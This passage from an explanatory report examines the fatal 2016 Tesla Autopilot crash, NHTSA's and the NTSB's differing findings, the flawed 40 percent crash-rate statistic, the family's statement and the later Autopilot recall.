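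In the filing, Tesla wrote that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reported that the company disagreed with NHTSA's findings. The remedy was an over-the-air update. Musk had said in 2016 that the word "recall" made no sense for this kind of change. In a description quoted by Teslarati, Tesla promised more prominent visual alerts and extra checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility" would eventually be suspended from Autosteer. The exact measures depended on each car's hardware.

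In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall remedy was enough, citing 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that in preliminary tests, the agency covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This suggests that the update had not made the torque check stricter, and that any earlier warnings depended on the camera.

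By January 2026 nearly 99 percent of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the update made drivers more attentive.

In July 2026, Tesla's support page still described a torque check, escalating alerts and a lockout for the rest of the trip, much as in 2016. The main addition is a cabin camera above the rear-view mirror, which helps detect whether the driver is attentive and triggers reminders to watch the road. In September 2026, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives urged federal regulators to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, including by drivers who fall asleep, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

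## Who was responsible: the regulator, the investigators, Tesla and the family

In 2017 NHTSA, Brown's family and the NTSB each gave a public account of the crash. The accounts seem to conflict, partly because NHTSA asked whether Tesla's cars had a safety defect, the family asked whether the car had killed Brown, and the NTSB asked why the crash happened and how to prevent another.

### NHTSA's finding of no defect

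NHTSA closed its investigation of 43,781 Teslas on 19 January 2017. It found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency braking, and no incident in which either had failed to work as designed. NHTSA treated the failure to brake for crossing traffic as a limitation of the technology of the time.

Misuse was a harder question because, under US case law, a car can have a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk when owners misuse it in foreseeable ways. NHTSA called distractions longer than seven seconds, like Brown's, "uncommon, but foreseeable", and ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and the company had tested safeguards against this. NHTSA concluded that Tesla appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk.

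NHTSA again gave no measurements to support this claim, which makes it the weakest step in its reasoning. The agency also left open the possibility of finding a defect later, writing that closing the case was not a finding "that no safety-related defect exists". Its next Autopilot investigation ended in the 2023 recall.

### The 40 percent figure

NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had dropped by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. Musk quoted the finding on Twitter the same day, and Bloomberg declared Autopilot "vindicated" in a headline.

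NHTSA explained in a footnote that the figure counted all miles driven before and after Autosteer was installed, not only miles on Autopilot. If a driver crashed while steering by hand, the crash still counted as "after Autosteer" if the car had the software. The figure therefore does not compare Autopilot with human driving.

NHTSA did not publish the underlying data. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research firm, requested them in February 2017, sued the Department of Transportation that June and received them in November 2018. It published its analysis in 2019 as *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. NHTSA had counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million), a 39 percent drop in the rate.

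The mileage data were a bigger problem than the crash counts. NHTSA needed each car's odometer reading at installation to separate the miles driven before it from the miles driven after. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after. The two readings matched for only 13 percent of the cars. For the rest, they differed or at least one was missing.

| Odometer readings | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
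|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the one after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

NHTSA counted the unknown miles as zero. For the 14,260 cars with only a later mileage reading, it counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles. For the 8,881 cars with a gap between two readings, it left out the nearly 60 million miles driven in between. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate look higher, and it inflated the "before" rate more because NHTSA had counted far fewer miles for that period.

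By a rough calculation, if half of the miles in those gaps were driven before installation and half after, the drop shrinks from 39 percent to about 21 percent. If all of them were driven before, the crash rate rose after installation. Neither calculation includes the unknown earlier miles of the 14,260 cars.

Among the 5,714 cars with exact readings, the crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. But this is poor evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. Quality Control Systems Corp. doubted the data, partly because its statistical model gave the odd result that cars driven farther were less likely to have crashed. NHTSA also did not request data on the same Tesla models without Autopilot, which would have been a natural control group. Some of the miles before Autosteer were driven before Tesla enabled automatic emergency braking, which could by itself have lowered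 the later crash rate.

The 40 percent figure is therefore not evidence that Autosteer made the cars safer, and the data are too poor to show that it made them less safe. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". That year the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13 percent fewer collision insurance claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

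### Deaths per mile

In 2016 Musk compared one death in 200 million miles on Autopilot with one in every 89 million miles driven in the United States. The Autopilot figure rested on a single death. At the national rate, 200 million miles would produce 2.2 deaths on average, but about a third of the time there would be one or none, so a system no safer than average driving could easily have produced Musk's figure. A second death would have raised the Autopilot rate to one in 100 million miles, close to the national rate.

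Tesla's figure in June 2016 had been one death in 130 million miles. It improved only because Tesla owners kept driving and the company counted no further deaths.

In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make carmakers report crashes and miles driven with automated systems switched on, to allow a fairer comparison. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring reports of serious crashes involving Level 2 systems. By the end of 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 of them, about 85 percent of the total, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). That share is a poor measure of relative safety because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, while other carmakers often learn of crashes late or not at all. The NTSB closed its recommendation in March 2026 and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

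### The family's statement

Brown's family kept silent for 16 months. On 11 September 2017, the day before the NTSB met to determine the cause of the crash, they spoke through their lawyers, the Cleveland firm Landskroner Grieco Merriman, in *Statement from the Family of Joshua Brown* (2017).

The family first defended Brown against press reports. Some outlets had claimed that he was driving well over 100 mph, though he had set the car to 74, and others that he was watching a Harry Potter film. The family said that investigators had found no such film, that nothing in the car could have played one, and that the first people to reach the car had confirmed none was playing.

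The car's data confirm the speed. The family slightly overstated its claim about the devices, because the NTSB recorded a phone and a laptop in the car. Investigators found no evidence that Brown was using either, although damage made the results inconclusive for the phone and one of his two laptops. The physical evidence therefore does not support the Harry Potter story.

The family also rejected reports that Brown had ignored seven reminders to hold the wheel. They argued that he had responded each time, because otherwise the car would have slowed and stopped. The trip data partly support them, since the second chime never sounded. But Brown did not keep his hands on the wheel "at all times", as Tesla's manual instructed. The car detected them for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use.

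This is harder to explain as ignorance, because Brown knew the car well. According to his family, he answered other owners' questions at Tesla store gatherings, and in his YouTube videos he stressed that the car was not autonomous and that drivers had to pay attention. The NTSB still concluded that the way he used Autopilot showed a lack of understanding of its limits. He may have known that he had to pay attention but misjudged how much attention an ordinary stretch of highway required.

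The family wrote that they had often heard that the car killed their son, and that this was "simply not the case". They said that neither Brown nor the car had detected the truck during "a small window of time". They believed that the technology had already saved many lives, though they gave no figures. They argued that people had also died in the early years of railways and cars, and that "zero tolerance for deaths would totally stop innovation and improvements".

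Whether Tesla should have built stronger safeguards into Autopilot remains an open question, even if nobody can expect a new technology to be perfect. The family acknowledged an exception for "blatant recklessness" and expected people to keep debating how much testing was enough. NHTSA estimated that the "small window" lasted at least seven seconds.

The family took pride in version 8.0, which they said contained many safety improvements that were "a direct result" of Tesla's research into the crash. Musk gave a slightly different account, saying he had wanted the radar change since late 2015.

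### The NTSB's probable cause

On 12 September 2017 the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It found that Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

The NTSB found no evidence that Brown was tired or impaired. The truck driver's blood contained THC, the active ingredient in marijuana, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had affected him. The Florida Highway Patrol officer who oversaw the blood test saw no signs of impairment. The truck driver refused to speak to NTSB investigators.

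The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's crash reports as evidence. The board determines a "probable cause" to help prevent future crashes, so it can name a design choice as a factor without implying that the company broke the law.

The NTSB's finding is compatible with NHTSA's because Autopilot could work as Tesla designed it, and as well as competing systems did, and still make it easy for a driver to stop watching the road. But the agencies disagreed about the safeguards. NHTSA thought Tesla had adequately addressed driver misuse, while the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's monitoring of the steering wheel was "not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement".

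Christopher Hart, the board member who criticized stopping in a travel lane, also objected to the name "Autopilot". He wrote that airline pilots know they still have work to do when an autopilot is flying, but ordinary drivers may conclude that they can stop paying attention. NHTSA's investigation had not covered the name.

### Which roads Autopilot was designed for

The NTSB recommended that Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions each was designed for, and develop better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged.

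The first recommendation concerns the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, which limited-access highways do not have, so the NTSB reasoned that such a system should switch on only on these highways. Tesla's cars already classified roads using GPS, map data and speed signs read by the camera.

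Version 8.0 varied the timing of the warnings by road type, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

Whether a restriction would have helped Brown depends on how Tesla defined a suitable road. Hart pointed out that US-27A was "arguably a highway", and the manual's general wording allowed highways. But in another passage Tesla specified highways with entry and exit ramps, which US-27A lacked. Tesla gave NHTSA a looser definition, saying that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings. US-27A had a divider at the crash site.

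Limiting Autosteer to roads with ramps would therefore have kept it off when Brown reached the truck, but limiting it to divided roads would not have. The NTSB estimated that he switched it on about 6.7 miles before the crash, on an undivided part of US-27A. A divider rule would have prevented that, but would have let him switch it on about a mile later.

Limiting Autopilot to roads with ramps would also have prevented its use at Delray Beach, where the truck came from a private driveway. The limit would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, in which Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the area between the highway and an exit ramp, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The board again found that ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

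Ford later showed that such a restriction was practical. Its hands-free BlueCruise system works only on roads the company has approved, and a camera tracks where the driver is looking. Even so, two Fords using it hit stationary vehicles on interstate highways in 2024, killing three people. The NTSB found that one driver had been distracted by the car's touchscreen and that the other was impaired and probably using a phone.

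### Tesla's reply to the recommendations

Tesla said publicly in 2017 that it would evaluate the NTSB's recommendations and be clear with customers that they had to stay attentive. The second promise did little to address the agency's complaint that instructions to drivers had not been enough.

The NTSB asks for a formal response to its recommendations within 90 days. In February 2020, more than two years after it made them, Claims Journal reported that Tesla had not sent one, which NTSB spokesman Chris O'Neil said was "not the norm." Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had explained how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the NTSB had accepted their answers.

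Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, raised the matter again in an October 2021 letter. She wrote that Tesla was testing more advanced software on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" that had allowed three fatal crashes, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. The other five carmakers had all described what they would do, but Tesla still had not officially responded, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

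Tesla had no legal duty to follow the recommendations. It did not reply to them, but it later used a cabin camera to check drivers' attention, which partly addresses the second. On the first, the NTSB was still drawing a contrast in March 2026 between Tesla's reliance on drivers to choose suitable roads and Ford's built-in limits.

The recommendation on driver engagement was also still open then. The NTSB rated five carmakers' responses acceptable and a sixth's unacceptable, but did not name the sixth. It is probably Tesla, the only company that had not replied by 2021.

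The status of the recommendation on road restrictions is less clear. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists it beside a related recommendation that asked two trade associations to alert their members to the issue. A note after both gives a closing date of 15 September 2024 for "this recommendation", which seems to mean the one to the trade associations.

NHTSA can set binding safety standards. But in March 2026, nearly ten years after Brown's death, Homendy complained in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial* that US carmakers were still "left to create and test to their own standards".
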